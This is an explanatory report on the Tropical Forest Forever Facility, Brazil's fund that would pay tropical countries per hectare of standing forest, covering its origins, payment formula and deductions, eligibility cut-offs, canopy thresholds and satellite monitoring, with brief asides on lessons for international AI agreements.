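# The Tropical Forest Forever Facility: paying countries per hectare of standing forest, and what the design offers AI agreements

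## What the facility is and where it came from

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) is an international fund that Brazil proposed in 2023 and launched in November 2025 at the UN climate summit in Belém. It would pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing rainforest, minus a steep deduction for each hectare they clear and a smaller one for each hectare that burns. Up to 74 developing countries could take part. Together they have more than one billion hectares of eligible forest, so a fully funded scheme would pay out about $4 billion a year. According to the official summary, TFFF's *Note conceptuelle 3.0* (2025), that would nearly triple current international funding for forests.

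As of December 2026, the facility has not paid any country. BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026) describes a facility that has an interim charter, a board and a home at the World Bank, but not the money it needs. The Global Forest Coalition, a campaign group that opposes the scheme, reports in *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) that backers had until the end of 2026 to raise a first $10 billion and had not done so by early November.

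### Why forests fall

A rancher who turns a patch of the Amazon into pasture keeps the income from the cattle, and the state gets some tax and exports. The standing trees stored carbon, fed rainfall and sheltered species, which mostly benefited people elsewhere, who paid nothing for it and have no say in the clearing. *The Economist*, in *To save the world's tropical forests, learn from Brazil*, cites a 2023 estimate that turning an ordinary piece of the Brazilian Amazon into pasture costs society around 30 times what the cattle are worth. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the clearing is a net loss for the world, though it can still be profitable for the rancher.

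The world lost 4.3 million hectares of tropical primary rainforest in 2025, an area about the size of Denmark, according to *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026), published by the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation. Loss fell 36 percent from the record set in 2024, partly because 2024 had been an extreme fire year. Much of the fall came from Brazil, where loss from causes other than fire dropped 41 percent as the government tightened enforcement. The 2025 loss was still 46 percent above that of a decade earlier. These figures include burned forest as well as cleared forest, so they differ from official deforestation figures, as Global Forest Watch (2026), the WRI platform that publishes the data, explains.

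At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed that rich countries should help pay for conservation in developing countries with large forests. In WRI's judgement, rich countries have largely failed to do so in the three decades since.

### Basic concepts

Deforestation is the removal of forest, usually to make room for crops, cattle or a mine. Degradation is damage, such as from fire, selective logging or a new road, that leaves the forest in place but thinner or poorer. The line between them is a convention. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025), the scheme counts a hectare as deforested when its canopy (the share of the ground that tree crowns cover) falls below a threshold of 20 to 30 percent. A forest can therefore lose many of its trees and still count as standing. Fire is the only form of degradation that would reduce a country's payment under the present design.

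Opportunity cost is what an owner or a state gives up by leaving the trees alone. Government of Brazil's *Tropical Forest Finance Facility (TFFF)* (2024), the first full outline of the scheme, put the net profit on a hectare of Brazilian soy at roughly $400 a year, though the officials warned in a footnote that they had not double-checked the number. Frederic Hache, co-founder of the EU Green Finance Observatory, a think tank, told Carbon Brief that the facility's payment of $4 a hectare was "ridiculous" and too little to displace crops grown for export. But each cleared hectare would also cancel the payment on at least a hundred standing ones, so the government would lose at least $400, about as much as the soy earns. The farmer would not bear that loss and would still earn the profit on the soy.

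Most existing schemes pay for something other than standing forest. REDD+, the UN framework for rewarding developing countries that cut their emissions from forest loss, measures those cuts against a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the payment, usually based on past years. If a country that has been clearing 100,000 hectares a year cuts that to 60,000, and its baseline is the old rate, it can claim payment for the carbon in the 40,000 hectares it spared. A country that never cleared much has a baseline close to zero, so it can claim almost nothing.

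Andrew Deutz, who runs global policy at the conservation group WWF, says in WWF's *COP30's big idea* that carbon markets reward "the D students for becoming B students" and offer nothing to a country that kept its forest all along. Gabon, the usual example, could in theory start cutting so that someone would pay it to stop. The Milken Institute, in an essay on the work of the financial firm that helped design the TFFF, also judges carbon credits a poor fit for countries with little deforestation.

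The TFFF would drop the baseline and pay for the forest that is standing, whatever would have happened without the payment. Some of the money would therefore go to forest that would have survived anyway, a problem known as a lack of additionality. If nobody was ever going to log a remote valley in the Congo Basin, paying $4 a hectare for it saves no trees. A baseline is meant to screen out such payments, but it is a guess about what would have happened without them, and sellers benefit from a generous guess. Brazil's designers preferred paying for some forest that was already safe to arguing over the guess.

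An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. It would have to pay for restraint, such as not starting a very large training run, and nobody can observe the run that would otherwise have happened. People who design such agreements look at the TFFF because it is a worked-out plan for paying countries to refrain from something without estimating what they would otherwise have done.

Leakage is harm that moves elsewhere when it is stopped in one place. The TFFF covers only moist broadleaf forest in the tropics and subtropics, so if Brazil's government keeps a soy grower out of the Amazon, the grower might clear land in the Cerrado, the country's savanna, without reducing Brazil's payment. WRI names the Cerrado and the Miombo woodlands of southern Africa among the places where clearing might move. The draft rules would make countries report on these other forests too, and a marked rise in clearing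 there could put payments on hold. WRI thinks the idea is sound but hard to carry out, because dry, sparse woodland is difficult to monitor.

### Two arms

The name TFFF refers both to the whole scheme and to one of its two parts. The other part, the Tropical Forest Investment Fund (TFIF), is a separate legal entity that is meant to raise $125 billion, invest it in bonds that yield more than its own borrowing costs, and pass on what remains after paying its lenders. Governments and foundations would provide $25 billion as sponsor capital, long-term loans that take losses before other lenders do. Private investors would provide the other $100 billion by buying senior bonds, which the fund repays first. The Facility itself, which the World Bank's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility* page calls the "disbursement arm", checks each country's satellite record against the rules and sends the yearly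 forest payment, at least 20 percent of which must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. It has its own board but no legal personality, and according to TFFF it would act under the World Bank's. It can pay out only what the investment fund has earned, so a country that lost no forest could still receive a smaller payment after a bad year in the bond market.

### From Lay's idea to the launch in Belém

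The idea of financing forests this way is older than Brazil's proposal. Saldinger and Chase-Lubitz (2025), in *How the multibillion-dollar COP30 forest facility came to be*, trace it to 2009 and to Kenneth Lay, then treasurer of the World Bank (not the Enron chairman of the same name). Lay assumed that large governments would never donate enough money, and did not want forests competing with other causes for the same aid budgets. "So we made it an investment rather than a grant," Lay told Saldinger and Chase-Lubitz. A government that lent to the fund would be repaid with interest. Lay still thinks this could appeal to Washington, and calls it "a very Republican-friendly proposal".

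Lay and others later developed the idea into a Tropical Forest Finance Facility, which they described in a 2018 article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. According to Carbon Brief, it was to be a kind of multilateral sovereign wealth fund that paid for performance. Rich countries and private investors would lend to the fund, which would buy the debt of tropical forest countries and pay out the surplus each year as "rainforest rewards". Much of this survives in the present scheme. One difference is that the fund may now buy bonds from anywhere in the world, including company bonds.

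In Brazil, the idea was combined with a separate wish to free forest funding from carbon accounting. In a Mongabay interview, *How to reward tropical forest conservation*, the Brazilian forester Tasso Azevedo recalled that the aim was a mechanism whose recipients would not first have to show large emissions cuts, unlike those of the Amazon Fund, Brazil's existing channel for foreign forest money. Marina Silva's return to the environment ministry in 2023 gave the plan an opening, and Brazil took it to COP28, that year's UN climate conference, in Dubai.

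The Government of Brazil then published the first of a series of concept notes on 5 July 2024, when the scheme was still called the Tropical Forest Finance Facility. The note acknowledged analytical help from Lay, the Wildlife Conservation Society and Lion's Head Global Partners, the London firm whose founder, Christopher Egerton-Warburton, is credited with the financial structure. The British government had provided key funding for the work. The note already contained most of today's scheme, including the $125 billion, the $4 a hectare and the hundredfold deduction. Brazil argued that existing programmes dealt mostly with flows such as reforestation, and that nobody simply rewarded a country for preserving its stock of forest.

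From September 2024, an informal steering committee met to work on the design. Its forest-country members were Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana, Indonesia and Malaysia. The second note, *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2025), came out on 24 February 2025 under the present name. At that point the list of possible sponsors still included the United States, according to Global Forest Coalition's *TFFF*. By the third note, only France, Germany, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom remained on the list.

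Concept Note 3.0 appeared on 21 August 2025 (Das, 2025, *Plant-for-the-Planet welcomes TFFF Concept Note 3*). The first note had left blank the share for the people who live in and look after the forest. By version 3.0 this was at least 20 percent, a provision that Indigenous and community representatives helped to write. The single deduction rate had become three, with a higher one for faster clearing and a lower one for fire. The number of eligible countries had risen from 67, a figure based on the World Bank's income threshold, to 74. Version 3.1 followed in October, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization bases its guidance to countries on it in *Forest Monitoring*. The World Bank, meanwhile, had agreed to act as trustee and interim host.

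Brazil launched the scheme on 6 November 2025, at the leaders' summit before COP30 in Belém. Fifty-three countries endorsed the launch declaration. According to COP30's *Over USD 5.5 billion Announced for Tropical Forest Forever Facility*, 34 of them, including China, were tropical forest countries that together hold over 90 percent of the developing world's tropical forest, and the other 19 were potential investors. In the declaration published by COP30, the signatories confirmed their "interest in, and political support to" the scheme but promised no money.

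About $2 billion of the headline $5.5 billion was unconditional on the day, nearly all of it from Brazil and Indonesia, which would themselves receive forest payments. The two countries reconfirmed $1 billion each, Portugal added $1 million, and the Netherlands gave $5 million towards the secretariat. Norway committed $3 billion over ten years, subject to conditions, which brought the total to about $5 billion. The $5.5 billion figure also counts France, which had said it would consider up to €500 million by 2030, again under conditions.

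Britain, which had helped fund the design and sat on the steering committee, put in no money at the launch. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Treasury thought the investment unaffordable. WWF welcomed the launch in *Historic $5 billion TFFF launch is the gamechanger nature and climate need* (2025), but said it was disappointed that several members of the committee had not come forward. Germany fully endorsed the facility but left the size of its contribution for a meeting between President Lula and Chancellor Merz the next day.

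## How a country's yearly payment is calculated

Each year the Facility would count each country's hectares of eligible standing forest, multiply them by a rate of about $4, subtract deductions for cleared or burned forest, and scale the result down if the investment fund had earned too little to pay every country in full. Brazil's officials set out this formula in *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, Concept Note 3.0 (August 2025). Press coverage of the launch three months later gave the same deductions.

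The payment details are still provisional. According to TFFF (2026), the interim board adopted a charter on 22 July 2026 that commits the Facility to annual payments based on the area of eligible forest. Work on the Operations Manual, which is meant to contain the detailed procedures, had not yet begun. The board could therefore still change the numbers, and Concept Note 3.0 allows the deductions to be revised as science and monitoring improve.

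### From hectares to dollars

The hectare count comes from satellite images and covers natural forest, including areas that have grown back, but not plantations. The rate per hectare starts at about $4 and rises each year with inflation, by at most 2 percent. With inflation at 2 percent or more every year, it would reach about $4.88 after ten years. If prices rose 5 percent in a single year, the rate would rise only 2 percent, and the payment would buy about 3 percent less. In *New financing mechanism for rainforest conservation* (2025), Andreas Hoel-Holt and Åsmund Sunde Valseth, analysts at the Norwegian consultancy Vista Analyse, point out that the payment remains as strong an incentive to keep the forest only if it grows as fast as the profit from farming the land. They note that the rate isn't tied to that profit.

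The deductions come off in hectares. One cleared hectare cancels the payment on 100 standing ones while the country's loss rate (the share of its eligible forest cleared in a year) is below 0.3 percent. Between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, the deduction is 200. One hectare degraded by fire cancels 35. For a country in the lower band:

Payment = rate × (standing hectares − 100 × cleared hectares − 35 × burned hectares)

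If the bracket comes out negative, the country gets nothing, but it never owes the Facility money.

At $4 per hectare, a country with 100 million hectares of eligible forest would receive $400 million in a year with no losses. If it cleared 200,000 hectares (0.2% of the forest) and fire damaged another 100,000, the clearing would cancel payment on 20 million hectares (20%) and the fire on 3.5 million. The country would be paid for the remaining 76.5 million hectares, a total of $306 million.

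Under the February 2025 edition of *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, the same country would have received $310 million, because each burned hectare then cancelled payment for only 25 hectares. Raising that number to 35 increased the deduction for a burned hectare from $100 to $140, which the reforestation charity Plant-for-the-Planet welcomed. The February edition also covered forest that is burned first and cleared later. If a burned hectare was cleared in a later year, payment for a further 75 hectares would be deducted, bringing the total to the same 100 as for clearing at once. With the fire deduction at 35, a further deduction of 65 would bring the total to 100.

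The first concept note, TFFF (2024), adjusted payments for forest loss in the preceding year. The February 2025 note also changed this to the average of the previous three years, for both clearing and fire. The change matters most for countries with an occasional terrible fire season. If fire ran through 3 percent of a country's forest in one year, a one-year calculation would wipe out that year's payment, because 35 times 3 percent is 105 percent. With a three-year average, the country would lose 35 percent of its payment in each of three years. It would lose slightly more in total, but it could still plan a budget.

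The last step scales the payment to the investment fund's income. If that income falls short, the amount per hectare falls for every country, though catch-up payments may follow if the fund recovers. At $3 a hectare, the country in the example would receive $229.5 million for the same conduct.

The fund's earnings are the main reason the rate might fall, but the number of hectares to pay for also matters. In an illustration in the February 2025 note, a full-size fund yields $3.4 billion a year for forest payments, less than the $4 billion needed to pay the full rate on all one billion eligible hectares. The $3.4 billion is enough only because clearing and fire reduce the number of hectares paid for. If every country joined and stopped clearing, and no forest burned, it would come to $3.40 a hectare.

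### Which hectares cost double

The wording of the 200 rate allows two readings. Under Concept Note 3.0, a country loses the payment for 100 hectares for each hectare cleared when its loss rate is below 0.3 percent, and for 200 hectares when the rate is between 0.3 and 0.5 percent. Taken literally, this means a country that passes 0.3 percent would lose the payment for 200 hectares for every hectare cleared that year, including the first. The Spanish and French editions of *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* have the same wording, so it is not a translation error. Mongabay's reporters read it literally. In the excerpt of their launch coverage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, "each hectare cleared is discounted at the value of 200 hectares" in the upper band.

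The earlier text, a February 2025 note, explicitly applies the 100 rate to clearing up to 0.3 percent of the forest and the 200 rate only to clearing beyond that. In the officials' example, a country has 200 million hectares of forest and clears 800,000. The first 600,000 hectares count a hundredfold and the remaining 200,000 two-hundredfold, which leaves 100 million hectares to pay for, or $400 million. The literal reading, which applies the 200 rate to all 800,000 hectares, would leave 40 million hectares and $160 million. Hoel-Holt and Valseth, who discussed the scheme with its secretariat, split the hectares in the same way as the note.

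The August wording seems to condense the February rule rather than change it, so the split reading is more likely. But a finance ministry could not be sure which reading applies until the board settles the matter in the Operations Manual, and the difference is large. The table shows the yearly payment under each reading to the country with 100 million hectares, at $4 a hectare and with 100,000 hectares burned in every case.

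| Hectares cleared | Loss rate | 200 applies only above 0.3% | 200 applies to every cleared hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $386 million | $386 million |
| 200,000 | 0.2% | $306 million | $306 million |
| 300,000 | 0.3% | $266 million | $266 million |
| 310,000 | 0.31% | $258 million | $138 million |
| 490,000 | 0.49% | $114 million | $0 |
| 510,000 | 0.51% | $0 | $0 |

On the split reading, each hectare cleared beyond 0.3 percent costs the country $800 instead of $400, so the payment falls faster but doesn't drop suddenly. On the literal reading, clearing hectare number 300,001 costs the country $120 million. A government near that threshold would have a strong reason to stop just short of it, and as strong a reason to dispute the satellite images if it had gone slightly over.

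The literal reading also makes the 0.5 percent limit pointless. Two hundred times 0.5 percent is 100 percent of the forest, so the payment would already have fallen to zero at that limit, and sooner in a country with fires. On the split reading, a country with no fires that clears exactly 0.5 percent still receives 30 percent of the full amount, or $120 million on 100 million hectares, but it loses all of it if it clears one more hectare.

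### What one more cleared hectare costs

A government in the lower band that lets a farmer clear one more hectare loses $400 that year through the deforestation discount, and $4 in every later year because the hectare no longer counts. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so economists mark it down by a yearly discount rate, which is unrelated to the deforestation discount. At a rate of 5 percent, $4 a year forever is worth $4 ÷ 0.05, or $80, today. Clearing the hectare therefore costs the government about $480, or $880 in the upper band on the split reading.

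Hoel-Holt and Valseth put the range at $450 to $850. They assumed payments that grow 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, which they say they chose arbitrarily. Under these assumptions, a stream of $4 annual payments is worth only $50, or $45 if it ends after 30 years. These choices don't change the range much, because most of the cost falls in the first year. Three-year averaging would matter a little more to a government short of cash. The $400 would be spread over three years at about $133 a year, which is worth $381 at a 5 percent discount rate.

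Without the deforestation discount, losing a hectare would cost the government $80. The discount multiplies that by six. Hoel-Holt and Valseth, defending the flat payment, point out that such a large penalty is possible only because the Facility also pays for a great deal of forest that nobody was going to clear, which gives it more money to withhold. A government that allows clearing in one place therefore puts at risk the $4 it receives for a remote hectare in no danger.

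Regrowth does not make up for clearing. A restored hectare of natural forest earns $4 a year like any other, while a cleared hectare costs the country $400 at once. A country that cleared 1,000 hectares and restored 1,000 would therefore receive about $400,000 less that year than if it had done neither. A burned hectare costs $140 but still earns $4 a year if enough of its canopy survives for it to count as forest.

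All of these figures depend on the rate. Because the Facility counts the deductions in hectares, a country that receives less per hectare also loses less per cleared hectare. If the rate settled at $2, the $480 loss would fall to $240, and at 40 cents it would fall to $48. One bad year reduces the loss less than a lasting fall does. With a rate of $2 this year and $4 afterwards, the loss would be $200 plus $80, or $280. In the best case for forests, where clearing and fires stop and the money stretches to $3.40 a hectare, a country that cleared again would still lose only $408 per hectare. A government that expected the fund to struggle would therefore expect to lose less by clearing, even before the fund had missed a payment.

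Whether $480 is enough to stop a government from allowing clearing depends on what the land would earn as pasture or a plantation, and on whether the government can control the people clearing it.

### Getting in and staying in

A country must meet several conditions before the formula applies to it. First, its forest loss rate must have averaged no more than 0.5 percent over the previous three years. In February 2025, officials had written "below 0.50%" and added that the rate must be lower in the year of joining than in the year before.

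Once a country has joined, its annual rate of forest loss must not rise. A United Nations note on the scheme describes the rule as a declining trend, "or at least maintenance". The stricter test in the February 2025 note required the rate to stay level or fall every year and never exceed the country's rate on joining. The officials proposed an allowance of 0.1 percent for events such as cyclones and earthquakes. A country that failed the test for one year would not be paid for that year. After two or more years of failure, the Facility would suspend payments for at least three years, and the country could return only if its loss rate was no higher than when it first joined. The officials also planned to consider lowering the permitted rates after three years.

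A strict year-on-year test would sometimes pay more to a country that clears more forest. Two countries might each have 100 million hectares, no fires and a starting loss rate of 0.4 percent. If the first cuts its rate to 0.1 percent and then lets it rise to 0.15 percent the following year, it collects $360 million in the first year and nothing in the second, because its rate rose. If the second cuts its rate to 0.38 percent and then 0.36 percent, it collects $216 million and $232 million. Over the two years the second country receives $448 million and the first receives $360 million, although the second has cleared almost three times as much forest.

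Forest loss does vary in this way. The February 2025 note gives yearly loss rates from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for all moist tropical forest in the developing world: 0.36 percent in 2019, 0.27 percent in 2020, 0.43 percent in 2021 and 0.19 percent in 2022. A country with those rates would not have been paid for 2021, even though its loss was under the limit every year.

Using the three-year average for the trend as well would remove most of the problem. The first country's average would fall from 0.3 to about 0.22 percent, so it would keep its payment. Hoel-Holt and Valseth describe the loss rate throughout as a three-year average, so the designers may intend this. The ceiling would still be a problem. A country that joined at 0.1 percent could not be paid at 0.2 percent, while one that joined at 0.3 percent and came down to 0.2 percent would receive 80 percent of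 the full amount. The countries that have protected their forests best, which carbon markets already leave out, would have the least room for a rise in forest loss.

The country must also name a satellite monitoring system. According to the United Nations' *Accessing the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2025), a session note from COP30, the country must show that this system is technically sound, transparent and autonomous, or use a verified system run by someone else. It must show that its public finances are transparent enough for it to receive the payments and track where they go, and it must publish a list of the policies and programmes that the money will support. Otherwise, the government decides how to spend the money.

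At least 20 percent of a country's payment must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, or $61.2 million of the $306 million payment. Under the February 2025 note, governments can pass the money on directly or through a local funding mechanism. It need not be paid in cash, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpt.

Finally, the payments must come on top of what a country already spends on its forests. This rule is meant to stop a finance ministry from cutting the forest agency's budget by $306 million when the Facility's $306 million arrives. In the first year, compliance is easy to check against the previous budget. By the tenth year it is much harder, because someone has to estimate what the government would have spent on forests without the Facility. The rule therefore reintroduces a small baseline, though Brazil's designers had dropped the baseline from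 the payment formula to avoid this sort of question.

### The cut-off at 0.5 percent

A country that loses more than 0.5 percent of its forest a year receives nothing. According to the February 2025 note, the deductions are meant to ensure that "only countries truly conserving forests are rewarded", and the limit serves the same purpose. WRI explains that the scheme rewards countries whose forest loss is already fairly low, rather than paying for cuts in deforestation, and hopes that other countries will want to join them. Countries above the limit would turn to REDD+ for support while they brought clearing under control, and the Facility would support them afterwards.

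Seventy-four countries meet the geographic and income tests, but how many pass the loss test depends heavily on the dataset. On the Joint Research Centre's figures, the eligible forests of the developing world as a whole lost an average of 0.31 percent a year from 2019 to 2022. On Global Forest Watch's figures, the rate over the last five years of reliable data was about 0.63 percent. If the tropics were one country, it would qualify on the first dataset, with about 68 percent of the full payment before any deduction for fire, and fail on the second. Brazil's officials expected the figures that countries submit to fall between the two, and the limit is also in that range. For a country near the limit, the choice of monitoring system could determine whether it gets any payment.

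A country above the 0.5 percent limit still has a reason to reduce its forest loss, but the incentive weakens the further above the limit it is. A country with 100 million hectares, no fires and a loss rate of 0.6 percent has to spare 100,000 hectares a year to reach the limit, where it would receive $120 million a year. That is $1,200 for each hectare spared, more than the formula offers at any loss rate below the limit. Starting from 1 percent, the country must spare 500,000 hectares for the same $120 million, or $240 each. Starting from 2 percent, it would receive $80 each. If it halved its clearing from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would do more for the forest than almost any other participant and still receive nothing.

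The three-year average also delays the reward. If a country's deforestation rate held at 0.6 percent for several years and then suddenly fell to 0.4 percent, its average would be 0.53 percent in the first year and 0.47 percent in the second. It would bear the whole cost of the first year without receiving a payment.

The scheme also gives countries little incentive to limit clearing once they stop qualifying for payments. Bård Harstad, an economist at Stanford, considers this a severe flaw. Harstad (2025), in *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*, observes that once deductions have reduced a payment to zero, further clearing costs the country nothing, and the scheme "has no bite". The same is true for a country over the 0.5 percent limit. If voters elect a government that wants to open the forest to mines and ranches, each hectare it clears below the limit costs $800. Once the country exceeds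 the limit and loses its last $120 million, it can clear as much as it likes without losing more money, at least until it wants to qualify for payments again.

The cut-off makes this worse than the formula requires. On the split reading, the deductions alone would bring the payment to zero at a loss rate of 0.65 percent. If the board removed the cut-off and let the deductions continue, there would be no sudden drop at 0.5 percent. A country at 0.51 percent would receive $112 million instead of nothing, and each further hectare lost, up to 0.65 percent, would still reduce its payment by $800. Some countries with fairly high loss rates would then be paid, which the designers wanted to avoid, although none would get more than 30 percent of the full amount.

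Harstad would go further and pay countries with loans that they must repay only if deforestation exceeds an agreed level. A government that let clearing rise too far would then owe money, whereas under the Facility's formula it only stops receiving payments. In discussing existing bonds that tie a country's interest rate to its forest cover, Harstad also argues that the sum at stake should rise in proportion to the clearing. A single threshold gives little incentive to a country that is confident of ending up well above or below it. Forest governments might not accept Harstad's loans, since they do not fully control who clears their forests. In Concept Note 3.0, Brazil promised them that the Facility's payments would be grants and that joining would create no financial obligations.

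## What counts as standing forest, and who measures it

Every year, the payment formula uses the number of hectares of eligible forest still standing in each country and the number lost. Both counts depend on how the rules define a forest and on who reads the satellite images.

### The area and the threshold

The Facility would pay for tropical and subtropical moist broadleaf forest, the type that covers most of the Amazon and Congo basins. *High Integrity Forest Finance Forever*, a Greenpeace briefing (Stoppel, Leonard and colleagues, 2025), traces the outline of this area to a 2017 scientific paper. Each country works out its exact boundaries within that outline and must explain any large deviation. It may also include mangroves next to the forest.

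In a 2025 analysis of Concept Note 3.0, the Brazilian research institute Inesc reports that the designers did not want governments to declare their own forest areas, because this could create perverse incentives. A government might leave out the districts where it expected clearing. With a fixed boundary, forest that grows back inside it also adds to the country's count, but new forest on land that had none before earns nothing.

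Inside the boundary, a hectare counts as forest only if its canopy cover is above a threshold, which the February 2025 draft put at 20 percent and Concept Note 3.0 at 20 to 30 percent. The hundredfold deduction applies to any hectare that drops below the threshold, even if some trees remain.

The February draft also required satellite images with a resolution of at least 30 metres and a smallest mapped patch of one hectare. A half-hectare clearing might therefore not show up in the count.

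### What a thinned forest earns

In Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30*, the ecologist Paul West calls the definition of forest the scheme's biggest flaw. Tropical forests typically have more than 80 percent canopy cover, so with a threshold of 20 percent, a hectare could lose three-quarters of its canopy and still qualify for its $4. West thinks this gives governments a reason to clear or degrade much of a forest before protecting it through the fund. The entry test would not stop them, because it covers only deforestation.

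The campaign group Fern objects to using the same 20 percent canopy cover threshold everywhere, including regions where primary forest has over 80 percent cover. Forest ecologists cited by Carbon Brief call the threshold "not scientifically credible" and say it would allow payments where companies are logging primary forest on an industrial scale.

The table shows what four hectares, each starting with 85 percent cover, would add to or subtract from a country's payment. The calculations use the $4 rate, the lower deforestation discount and a 20 percent threshold, and leave out the three-year averaging.

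| What happens to the hectare | How it counts | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standing | +$4 |
| Loggers thin it to 40% cover | Standing | +$4 |
| Fire thins it to 40% cover | Standing, degraded by fire | −$136 |
| Loggers thin it to 15% cover | Deforested | −$400 |

A government that wants both the timber and the payment would let loggers thin the forest to just above the 20 percent threshold. Stoppel and colleagues warn that this threshold could become a benchmark for future logging.

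Brazil's designers reply that including sparser forest gives countries an incentive to maintain it. Stoppel and colleagues accept this argument for peat and wetland forests and for some naturally open types of Amazon vegetation, which a higher threshold would exclude. For the moist forest that covers most of the humid tropics, they put the usual minimum at 50 percent and say that forest below that level becomes highly vulnerable to further degradation and collapse.

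The board could set one threshold for peat forest and a higher one for dense rainforest. It would then need a map of forest types, which governments would have reason to dispute, and a country could still thin a hectare from 85 to 51 percent canopy cover without losing any money. Stoppel and colleagues also suggest a stricter test, that canopy cover has not fallen since a starting year, which would catch logging at any level of cover. This would bring back a kind of baseline, but officials could measure it from old images instead of guessing what would have happened without the payment.

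### Fire counts and logging does not

The designers' main safeguard against thinning is the deduction for degradation, which would at first apply only to fire. According to Inesc, they chose fire because people cause most forest fires, and fires occur in many regions, affect large areas and damage the smaller trees. The charity Plant-for-the-Planet reports that they also consider degradation in general hard to monitor.

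Selective logging, in which a company takes only the most valuable trees, therefore doesn't reduce a country's payments. If loggers brought 100,000 hectares down from 85 to 45 percent cover, the government would still collect $400,000 a year for the area, but if a fire did the same damage, it would lose $14 million. New roads and the fragmentation of large forests also carry no penalty, as long as the canopy stays above the threshold.

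Plant-for-the-Planet estimates that fire directly causes about a third of degradation. Stoppel and colleagues cite global figures for 2023, when about 6 million hectares of forest disappeared and more than 60 million lost ecological integrity. These figures suggest that a scheme that mostly counts clearing misses much of the damage, but they cover all forests, so they do not show how much the Facility would miss in the tropics.

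Logging can still cost a country money indirectly. It opens the canopy and dries out the forest, and Stoppel and colleagues say it more than doubles the risk of fire. But this gives countries only a weak incentive to avoid logging. If logging raised the yearly chance of fire on a hectare from 1 to 2 percent, the expected deduction would rise by only $1.40 a year.

The fire-only rule is meant to be temporary. The designers planned a review three years after the first payment and another every five years after that, and Plant-for-the-Planet reports that these reviews can only tighten the criteria. An expert committee would add other forms of degradation. Stoppel and colleagues see no need to wait, because data on logging roads, thinning canopy and the loss of large trees are already freely available.

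Inesc has the opposite worry, that the criteria already equate conserved forest with untouched forest and so penalise the Indigenous peoples and local communities who live off it. Deducting for every loss of canopy could make this worse, unless the rules distinguished a village cutting wood for its houses from a timber company. Satellite images show how much canopy has been lost, but often not who removed it or why.

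### Who reads the images

Each country would report its own forest area and losses every year, using its own satellite monitoring system if the system passes an assessment. The country sends details of the system to the Facility's secretariat, which passes them to a third party to check. If the system fails, or the country has none, the Facility can use data from an outside provider. A system that passes is reassessed every five years.

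MapBiomas, which Dialogue Earth (2025) mentions as an example of outside monitoring, tracks forest cover in South America and Indonesia and plans to expand to Africa. Many countries may need something like it. A critic of an early draft told Devex, a news outlet on international development, that Brazil's monitoring is so advanced that its officials may not have recognised how far behind many other countries are.

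The assessment matters because the government that reports the losses also receives the money. An agreement on AI restraint would have the same problem. Of the qualities the United Nations note requires of a system, autonomy is probably the hardest to establish, since most national monitoring agencies answer to the government whose payment depends on their figures.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says it leads the drafting of the eligibility and monitoring sections of the Operations Manual, together with the World Bank and INPE, Brazil's space research institute. It also leads the expert group on better ways to monitor degraded forest, assesses national systems, and helps countries produce data that meet the Facility's standards. For 2026 it planned to support seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

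FAO and INPE have the experience for this work, but each has a potential conflict of interest. FAO would be helping countries meet standards it had helped to write. INPE is part of the Brazilian government, which stands to gain most, since Plant-for-the-Planet's *Three days to TFFF launch* estimates that Brazil would qualify for 31 percent of all payments. The third party that checks the systems would need to be independent of both.

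The drafting has been slow. Plant-for-the-Planet (2026) reported in the spring that Andrew Deutz of WWF wanted an expert panel to spend six to eight months improving the monitoring approach. In late September, officials from the World Bank, FAO, Brazil, Norway, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo were due to hold a session on approaches to eligibility and monitoring.

Outsiders could check some of the results. Under the plans WWF describes, countries and the secretariat must publish data and reports on forest cover, deforestation, degradation and payments. Researchers could compare a reported clearing with other satellite images, but only if the maps are released along with the national totals. By November 2025, when Plant-for-the-Planet published its estimates, no country had released its data model.

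Indonesia's payments from the fund could depend on its own count of deforestation. Plant-for-the-Planet estimates that the country could receive up to $447 million a year, but only once its deforestation rate starts to fall. Indonesia has also pledged $1 billion to the fund, and TFFF lists it among the seven members of the interim board.

Indonesia's fires raise a similar problem. *Forest fires cloud Indonesia's bid for conservation funding at COP31* (Hadi, 2026) reported, using Forestry Ministry data, that about 202,000 hectares of land and forest had burned by July 2026. If all of that were eligible forest, the deduction would come to about $28 million. Some of it was presumably farmland or scrub, for which there would be no deduction. The Indonesian government would also supply the figures for how much was forest, unless the Facility used outside data.

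### How a small error becomes a large sum

Even honest observers can report widely different rates of forest loss, as Global Forest Watch and the Joint Research Centre do. Plant-for-the-Planet compared their datasets and notes that both start from the same Landsat satellite images but define forest differently. For Myanmar, there is three times as much eligible forest in the Global Forest Watch data as in the Joint Research Centre data, although for many countries the difference is negligible.

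Neither dataset fits the Facility's rules. The Joint Research Centre maps only tropical forest, so it leaves out subtropical countries, and users cannot exclude forest below the canopy threshold. Global Forest Watch records the loss of tree cover even where the trees will grow back, so it probably overstates deforestation.

The deforestation discount magnifies errors in the count of cleared hectares. Suppose a country has 100 million hectares of eligible forest and its map wrongly marks 0.05 percent of them, or 50,000 hectares, as cleared. At a discount of 100 to 1, the country loses payment on 5 million hectares. That is $20 million, or 5 percent of the $400 million it would receive before deductions. In the upper band, where the discount is 200 to 1, it loses $40 million. If the map had instead left out 50,000 hectares from the start, so that they never showed up as a loss, the country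 would lose only $200,000 a year.

An error of 0.05 percent is one hectare in 2,000, a demanding standard for a map of a rainforest that is often under cloud. Some mistakes would cancel out, because a map that marks standing forest as cleared in one place may miss real clearing in another. The three-year average would also smooth out errors that vary from year to year. But errors that run in the same direction every year would remain, as they would if a system kept missing small farm plots.

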